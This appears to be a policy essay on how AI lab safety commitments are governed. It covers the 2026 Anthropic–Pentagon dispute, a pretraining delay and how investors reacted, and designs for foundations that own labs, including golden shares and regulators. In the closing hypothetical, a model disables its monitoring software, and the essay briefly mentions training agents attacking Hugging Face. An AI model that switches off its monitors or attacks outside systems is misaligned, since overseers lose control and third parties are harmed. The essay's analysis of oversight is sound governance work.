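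The Pentagon dispute was close to such a test. Anthropic was letting employees sell shares when the government threatened its business, so they had a financial reason to want a deal. But some investors told Reuters that Amodei could not give in without alienating a core group of employees. Although staff at OpenAI and Google owned shares in Anthropic's competitors, they also backed Anthropic in an open letter, as Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon standoff unites industry, exposes AI’s new fault lines* (2026) reported.

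Employees' power to leave can therefore protect a commitment as well as threaten it. Amodei makes a similar point about recruitment. He asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. As Anthropic's chief executive, he isn't a neutral source on its appeal, but his account fits how staff behaved in the dispute.

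Share ownership may still have an effect. Employees gave up nothing up front by opposing autonomous weapons, and Anthropic's app became the most downloaded in Apple's store within days. A dispute in which safety made the company less popular would be a harder test.

### A delay that investors did not punish

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

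Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. And it promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

The company's managers seem to have made these decisions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the delay, which begins "We recently decided" and mentions neither the board nor the LTBT. Staff may have encouraged the managers. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's employees had also signed a letter calling for labs to coordinate their pace.

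Investors did not seem to mind the delay. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day. That added roughly $130 billion to the company's value. The wider market and other news in Amodei's essay may explain part of the rise, but if shareholders had expected the delay to cost them a great deal, the price should have fallen.

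They may have been calm because the delay was small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that delaying the training run pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its other research, which makes up most of the work towards more capable models, while the training run is delayed.

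The 14-day wait would have more effect if Anthropic kept it up. The AI Futures Project estimates that a sustained wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

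Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters can both be right, because if Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would give up half its lead, yet the world would reach dangerous capabilities at nearly the same time. Anthropic cited this problem in February when it dropped its promise to pause, but in November it accepted some of the disadvantage on its own.

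Some readers doubted that Anthropic sacrificed anything by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee could easily expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't settle the question without Anthropic's training schedule.

The episode shows that managers can choose caution when investors lack the votes to stop them, but that caution may not last, because managers who can delay a training run on their own authority can also restart it. Before the November announcement, Adler had told Fortune that the labs needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

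### The likeliest causes

| Decision | Likeliest source of pressure | Investors' visible role | Strength of evidence | Would a mission-bound foundation have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google deletes its ban on weapons, February 2025 | Governments as customers | None | Weak | Possibly, with a specific ban in its charter |
| OpenAI adds its exception for rivals' releases, April 2025 | Rivals | None | Moderate | Probably not; a nonprofit already controlled OpenAI |
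| Anthropic ends its unilateral promise to pause, February 2026 | Rivals, as managers expected them to behave | None | Moderate | Perhaps delayed it |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | The state | Large backers sought a settlement | Strong | No; it could only help the lab hold out |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Managers, perhaps encouraged by staff | None; the shares rose | Moderate | No; managers chose caution themselves |

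Investors are not the most likely cause of any change in the table. Their influence may be greater than it appears, because outsiders can read a new policy but not the conversations that led to it. There is much clearer evidence that investors shaped the labs' structures than their safety policies. OpenAI's backers wrote deadlines for its restructuring into their contracts, but nobody has found a similar clause about the Preparedness Framework.

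In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". The phrase covers both a lab's fear of losing customers to a rival and its investors' desire for a return. A foundation can weaken the pressure from investors, but a lab that needs revenue to pay for its computers will still fear losing customers.

### How to tell investors from rivals

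The labs' internal documents could do much to show whether investors or competition caused a change in safety policy. The most useful would be dated drafts of each policy, board papers, and the company's correspondence with investors. If investors caused the change, their complaints or funding conditions should predate the first draft that contains it. If competition caused it, the early drafts should refer to rivals' launches and safeguards, and investors should have heard about the change only after managers had settled on it.

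Managers may anticipate what investors want, so investors may have influenced a decision even if none of them complained. Financial forecasts would help identify the source of the pressure. Warnings in managers' memos about a lower valuation in the next funding round would suggest that it came from investors, while warnings about losing customers to a competitor would suggest that it came from rivals. Many memos would probably mention both, so investigators would also need to know whether managers had considered keeping the commitment and accepting a lower share price.

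Another test would be to compare decisions over time, because having enough cash for several years should ease the pressure on a lab from investors but not from rivals. Anthropic's record fits the investor explanation a little, since it gave up its promise to pause before the IPO took place and announced its delay soon after the IPO had added to its cash. But in the nine months between those decisions, its models also became more capable and calls for a slowdown grew much louder, so we can't separate the causes using one company's history.

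Anthropic's own policy provides a sharper test. The company has promised to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Keeping that promise once it has such a lead would support its claim that rivals were the obstacle. Releasing the model anyway would rule out competition as the reason, and the next places to look would be its investors, its managers and the shares its staff own.

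## What rules a lab-owning foundation would need

A lab's founders could borrow most of the rules they need from existing companies and laws, though no foundation seems to have combined them. The strongest set of rules would require the foundation to block untested models and would give it money that doesn't depend on the lab's success. It would also separate the foundation's board from the lab's managers and investors, and let a public authority step in if the board failed. The lab would still have to compete with rivals that have no such rules.

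### A general mission or specific duties

A founder could give the foundation a general mission, such as making sure AI benefits humanity, or a specific duty, such as blocking each model's release until it passes a named test. A general mission covers dangers nobody foresaw when the founder wrote the charter, but directors can use it to defend almost any release.

A specific duty is easier to enforce than a general mission. Foundation supervisors in Europe generally can't overrule a company's business decisions, and under a general mission, releasing a model looks like a business decision. If the charter requires the foundation to prevent the release of untested models, allowing such a release becomes a breach that a supervisor can act on.

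Specific duties have their own problems. Tests go out of date, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests, and a lab can train a model to pass a known test without making it safer. The charter could avoid some of these problems by naming who chooses the tests instead of the tests themselves. It might require the foundation to use all its powers to prevent the release of a highly capable model until an outside evaluator, whom the foundation picks and pays, reports that the model meets the lab's published safety standard. The charter could also keep the general mission to cover dangers the tests miss.

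A foundation's charter doesn't bind the company, so the same duty should also be in the company's articles, its basic internal rules. One model is Tony's Chocolonely, a Dutch chocolate company that campaigns against child labour. Its articles include its mission and five sourcing principles, and an independent foundation can veto changes to those clauses, according to Bates Wells' *Tony’s Chocolonely’s Golden Share model*.

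The duty also needs protection from the foundation's own board. In June 2026, Denmark's business minister proposed a bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026), under which the foundation authority may approve a change of purpose only if the existing purpose has become unsuitable, or impossible or difficult to follow. Most other changes need only be necessary or appropriate and in the foundation's interest. The board needs permission even if the charter says it can make changes itself. *Fonde får friere tøjler* (Eisenberg, 2026) reports that Parliament has since passed the reform, which affects about 1,300 foundations.

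A founder using the Danish system should therefore put the testing duty in the purpose clause. Even then, a board could argue that the duty had become unsuitable because rivals were releasing similar models untested. The charter could state that competition is no reason to weaken the duty, but the authority might not treat this statement as binding.

### Money without a stake in the lab

The OpenAI Foundation can pay its own experts but loses money if the lab delays a model. Anthropic's trust doesn't lose money from a delay, but it can't pay its own experts. A founder could try to set up a foundation that avoids both problems.

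Some companies give the profits to one body and the votes to another. In *Stewardship Ownership Foundation*, Koele calls this the double foundation model and lists Patagonia and Bosch as examples. Eldar and Ørberg explain that Patagonia's split saves tax because the nonprofit that receives the profits doesn't run the business, so its income counts as passive.

The same split would keep people who want to make grants away from decisions about a lab's models. The body with the votes would still need money for experts, which an endowment could provide. Suppose it needs $50 million a year, with $30 million for 60 specialists and $20 million for outside tests. If it can safely spend 4% of its endowment each year, it needs an endowment of $1.25 billion. A lab worth $1 trillion could cover this with one gift of 0.125% of its shares. The foundation would have to sell those shares at once and avoid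 investing in other AI companies.

The foundation should secure its money early, but a $1.25 billion endowment would be a quarter of the value of a $5 billion lab. A young lab could instead promise the foundation a fixed share of its revenue in a contract that managers can't cancel. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 0.1% of revenue would be about $68 million a year. This would give the foundation a small financial interest in the lab's sales, but a delay that cost the lab $6.8 billion in revenue would cost the foundation only $6.8 million. An endowment could replace these payments once the lab was worth more.

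### Directors, information and successors

Nobody should vote on both the foundation's board and the lab's. Hansmann and Thomsen's results favour one or two shared directors, but a non-voting observer, like Christiano at OpenAI, can bring the foundation much of the same information without having to defend the lab's decisions.

The foundation's directors should own no shares in the lab. The Danish bill suggests how widely to apply such a rule. It treats directors' spouses, partners, parents, children and siblings as connected to the foundation, along with companies in which a director or partner holds at least 5%. The foundation has to disclose its dealings with all of them. A lab's foundation would need to ban holdings, not just disclose dealings, and would need a much lower threshold, since somebody with 0.001% of a $1 trillion lab has $10 million at stake. Many of the people who understand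 AI best have worked at labs and still own shares, so a strict ban would exclude them until they sold.

Directors also need information that the lab's managers haven't selected for them. OpenAI's agreements entitle its foundation to staff and research from the company. But people on loan from a lab may worry about their careers there, so the foundation should employ at least some specialists itself. These specialists should be able to see raw test results, and any employee of the lab should be able to contact them without going through a manager.

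How the foundation replaces its directors may matter more than who the original ones are. If directors choose their own successors, neither founders nor investors can take over the board, but nobody can correct it if it drifts from the mission. Danish law limits founders' influence by requiring at least a third of the board to be independent of the founder and the founder's family, according to Eldar and Ørberg. The British fair-trade coffee company Cafédirect gives some power to the people it is meant to help. Two of its eight directors are farmers, according to Cafédirect's *Farmer voice*.

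A lab's mission protects the whole public, which can't easily elect a foundation's directors. A foundation might let its existing directors fill three of nine seats, scientific academies fill three, and consumer and civil-liberties groups fill the rest. If each director served a single nine-year term and one term ended each year, replacing a majority would normally take five years. The outside bodies might choose eminent people who know little about AI. A lab could also try to win those bodies over with donations, so the charter would have to exclude any body that takes the lab's money.

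### Who watches the foundation

Denmark's system for supervising foundations is the strongest of the three compared below, at least on paper. The comparison draws mainly on Eldar and Ørberg. The British column covers England and Wales, and the American column covers public charities, the category that OpenAI's nonprofit used.

| | Denmark | England and Wales | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main supervisor | Danish Business Authority | Charity Commission | State attorneys general, with the tax authority |
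| Inspect | Can demand information | Can open inquiries and demand documents | Can demand information |
| Remove directors | Yes | Yes | Not directly; an attorney general may ask a court |
| Sue | Donors can sue the foundation | Donors have no special right; interested people need permission | Attorneys general can sue; donors generally can't |
| Block a charter change | Yes | Yes, if it alters the charity's purposes | Depends on the state, and may require a lawsuit |

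*Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (Retsinformation) also lets the Danish authority order a foundation's board to correct a breach of its charter. The 2026 bill lets the authority dismiss a director who has proved unsuited to the job but won't step down. It also requires the foundation's auditor to tell the authority at once about any significant breach of the law or charter.

A lab's foundation could copy that last rule by giving its outside safety evaluator the same duty. Financial auditors can report missing money, but few could tell whether somebody had run a safety test properly.

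Danish officials have no known experience of judging an AI model, and the British record doesn't show whether a charity regulator could do it. Eldar and Ørberg praise the Charity Commission, but the two inquiries they describe were about money, and an official can spot improper spending much more easily than a weak safety test. At the Cowesby Trust, none of the spending had furthered the charity's purpose, and the Commission banned a former trustee from such posts for ten years. The other charity, Fashion for Relief, had spent heavily on luxury travel.

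Two U.S. state attorneys general obtained the terms that now bind OpenAI, which shows that state officials can act. But those terms apply to only one company, and Eldar and Ørberg consider state enforcement generally weak because officials have few resources and seldom intervene.

### What Eldar and Ørberg would change

Eldar and Ørberg want the law to guard less against founders and donors and more against investors. They would ban anyone with a financial stake in the company from its nonprofit's board, and require the nonprofit to disclose who owns the company and how much influence outside investors have. No country they studied explicitly requires such disclosure, and neither rule would end a lab's dependence on investors' money.

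They defend a role for founders, who may protect the mission better than anyone. At an AI lab, this argument conflicts with their own rule, which would treat Anthropic's founders as investors because each owns shares worth billions of dollars. The rule would also exclude several former OpenAI employees, however much they knew about safety, unless they sold their shares.

Eldar and Ørberg propose certification for companies that help an identifiable group. They doubt certification would work for responsible AI, so they would have an AI lab's nonprofit file regular reports on how the company pursues the mission. A supervisor would review the reports, investigate when necessary, and in serious cases remove a nonprofit board that kept refusing to use its votes for the mission. The board could challenge its removal in court.

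These proposals would help most against a lab that had plainly abandoned its purpose. They would do less about a single dangerous release, because a supervisor reading a yearly report would learn of it months later, so a lab's foundation would need to file a report before each major release. But a partner at the accounting firm PwC warned in Eisenberg's article that a new disclosure duty in the Danish reform could cause confusion and needless bureaucracy.

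### Golden shares and purpose trusts

A founder who doesn't want a foundation to control the whole lab could give the foundation a golden share, which lets its holder veto certain decisions. The share usually carries no claim on profits, and issuing more shares doesn't weaken the veto. Investors may accept this more readily than full control because the company's ordinary directors still run the business.

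A golden share's powers depend on its wording. At Cafédirect, a separate Guardian Share Company can overrule any decision, even one by shareholders, that "could derail our good work". The foundation at Tony's Chocolonely can veto changes to the mission clauses in the company's articles. If a lab copied Tony's version, the foundation could stop the lab from deleting its testing rule but might not be able to stop a release that broke it. The lab's golden share would have to cover releases explicitly. Even then, its holder could block a release but couldn't order a test or dismiss a chief executive who hid the results.

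A government could hold the golden share itself. In June 2025 the United States took a permanent golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, according to ECGI's *Golden shares and new state capitalism*. The share came with a board seat and vetoes over major decisions. A government has more power to resist investors than any foundation, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may want a lab to loosen its own limits.

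A perpetual purpose trust is another light form. It serves a purpose instead of particular people, and Delaware has allowed such trusts to be non-charitable since 2008. Patagonia's founder used one so that he and his family could keep the company committed to the environment. Because the trust can hold all the votes without being a charity, founders have great freedom in designing it.

That freedom weakens enforcement. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could complain, and attorneys general usually don't supervise it if it isn't a charity, so the founder has to name someone to enforce it. Anthropic's trust is also a purpose trust, and it relies partly on shareholders to enforce it. A safer choice would be an outside group that owns no shares, has money for lawyers and can go to court if the trustees ignore their duties.

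### A mission that creditors imposed

Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, got its new mission through bankruptcy. Purdue Pharma (2021) announced a plan under which trusts that fund the response to the opioid crisis would own its successor. That plan failed after the Supreme Court rejected the legal protection it gave Purdue's owners, the Sackler family. Under a later plan, a nonprofit foundation owns the successor, Knoa Pharma (2026), which began operating in May 2026. The Justice Department, states and victims helped design it.

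Knoa still makes and sells OxyContin but can't market it, and it has no obligation to maximise profits, according to BINJ's *Just Say Knoa* (2026). It must also supply millions of doses of addiction treatments and overdose medicines. A company that gives up sales of a profitable product to protect the public is a closer model for a safety-minded lab than Carlsberg or Novo Nordisk. The marketing ban is also a good example of a specific duty, because outsiders can easily see whether the company is advertising.

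Knoa's way of distributing its surplus revenue is a weaker model. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025) says that this revenue goes to state and local governments and to the foundation, for work against the opioid crisis. The owner and some of the governments that might police Knoa therefore gain when it sells more. The company is too new to show whether its board will resist the temptation to increase sales.

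Purdue's creditors could impose these rules because the company had no other way out of bankruptcy. By then, the opioid crisis had killed about 900,000 people since 1999, according to PharmaVoice. A court might impose similar terms on an AI lab after a disaster, but a lab's foundation has to work before one happens.

### One contested release

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion adopts the strongest of these rules. Its foundation has an endowment, nine independent directors and a duty to block any highly capable model that fails an outside evaluation. Four days before the lab plans to release a model, the evaluator finds that the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. The lab's managers think they can fix this after the launch, and a rival is about to release a similar model.

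The evaluator has to send its report to both the foundation and the managers, so they learn of the danger at the same time. If the managers release the model anyway, the evaluator must tell the public authority at once. But nobody would learn of a danger that the evaluator didn't test for. The arrangement could also fail if a model does harm before its release, as happened in 2026, when agents in training at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. So the evaluator would need access during training, which is expensive and gives outsiders a chance to leak the lab's secrets.

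The foundation then has to stop the release by Friday. Its charter could let any three of its nine directors impose a 30-day hold and require a majority for a longer one. If each director independently had a 40% chance of recognising a real danger from the evidence, at least three would recognise it 77% of the time, but a majority would do so only 27% of the time. The three-director rule would also cause more false alarms, delaying about 5% of safe releases if each director had a 10% chance of objecting to a safe model. A majority rule would delay almost none.

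These figures assume that the directors judge independently. They won't if they all rely on the same briefing from the chief executive, which is another reason for the foundation to have its own specialists.

Neither the lab's board nor its shareholders can overrule the hold, but managers can threaten to resign, staff can threaten to join the rival, and a government can threaten the lab's contracts. After 30 days the foundation's directors might give in. They could replace the evaluator with a more lenient one without openly breaking the charter, so the charter should forbid them to change evaluators during a dispute.

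If the foundation's directors allow the release while the model is still failing its safety tests, the authority can remove them or order them to comply. In Denmark a donor could also sue the foundation. A member of the public who feared the model would probably have no right to sue before it caused harm. Even a successful case might come too late, because a court usually needs weeks or months and can't undo what people have already done with the model. The authority would need the power to order a temporary halt within days.

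If a rival's release brings back nearly all of the risk that the lab's delay removes, the strict duty makes the lab wait for too little benefit. An exception for such cases would avoid this, but managers could use it whenever a competitor was careless. The charter could require the public authority to approve each exception. The authority would then need its own AI experts and would have to decide within days, and no foundation supervisor in Denmark, Britain or the United States is known to be able to do that.
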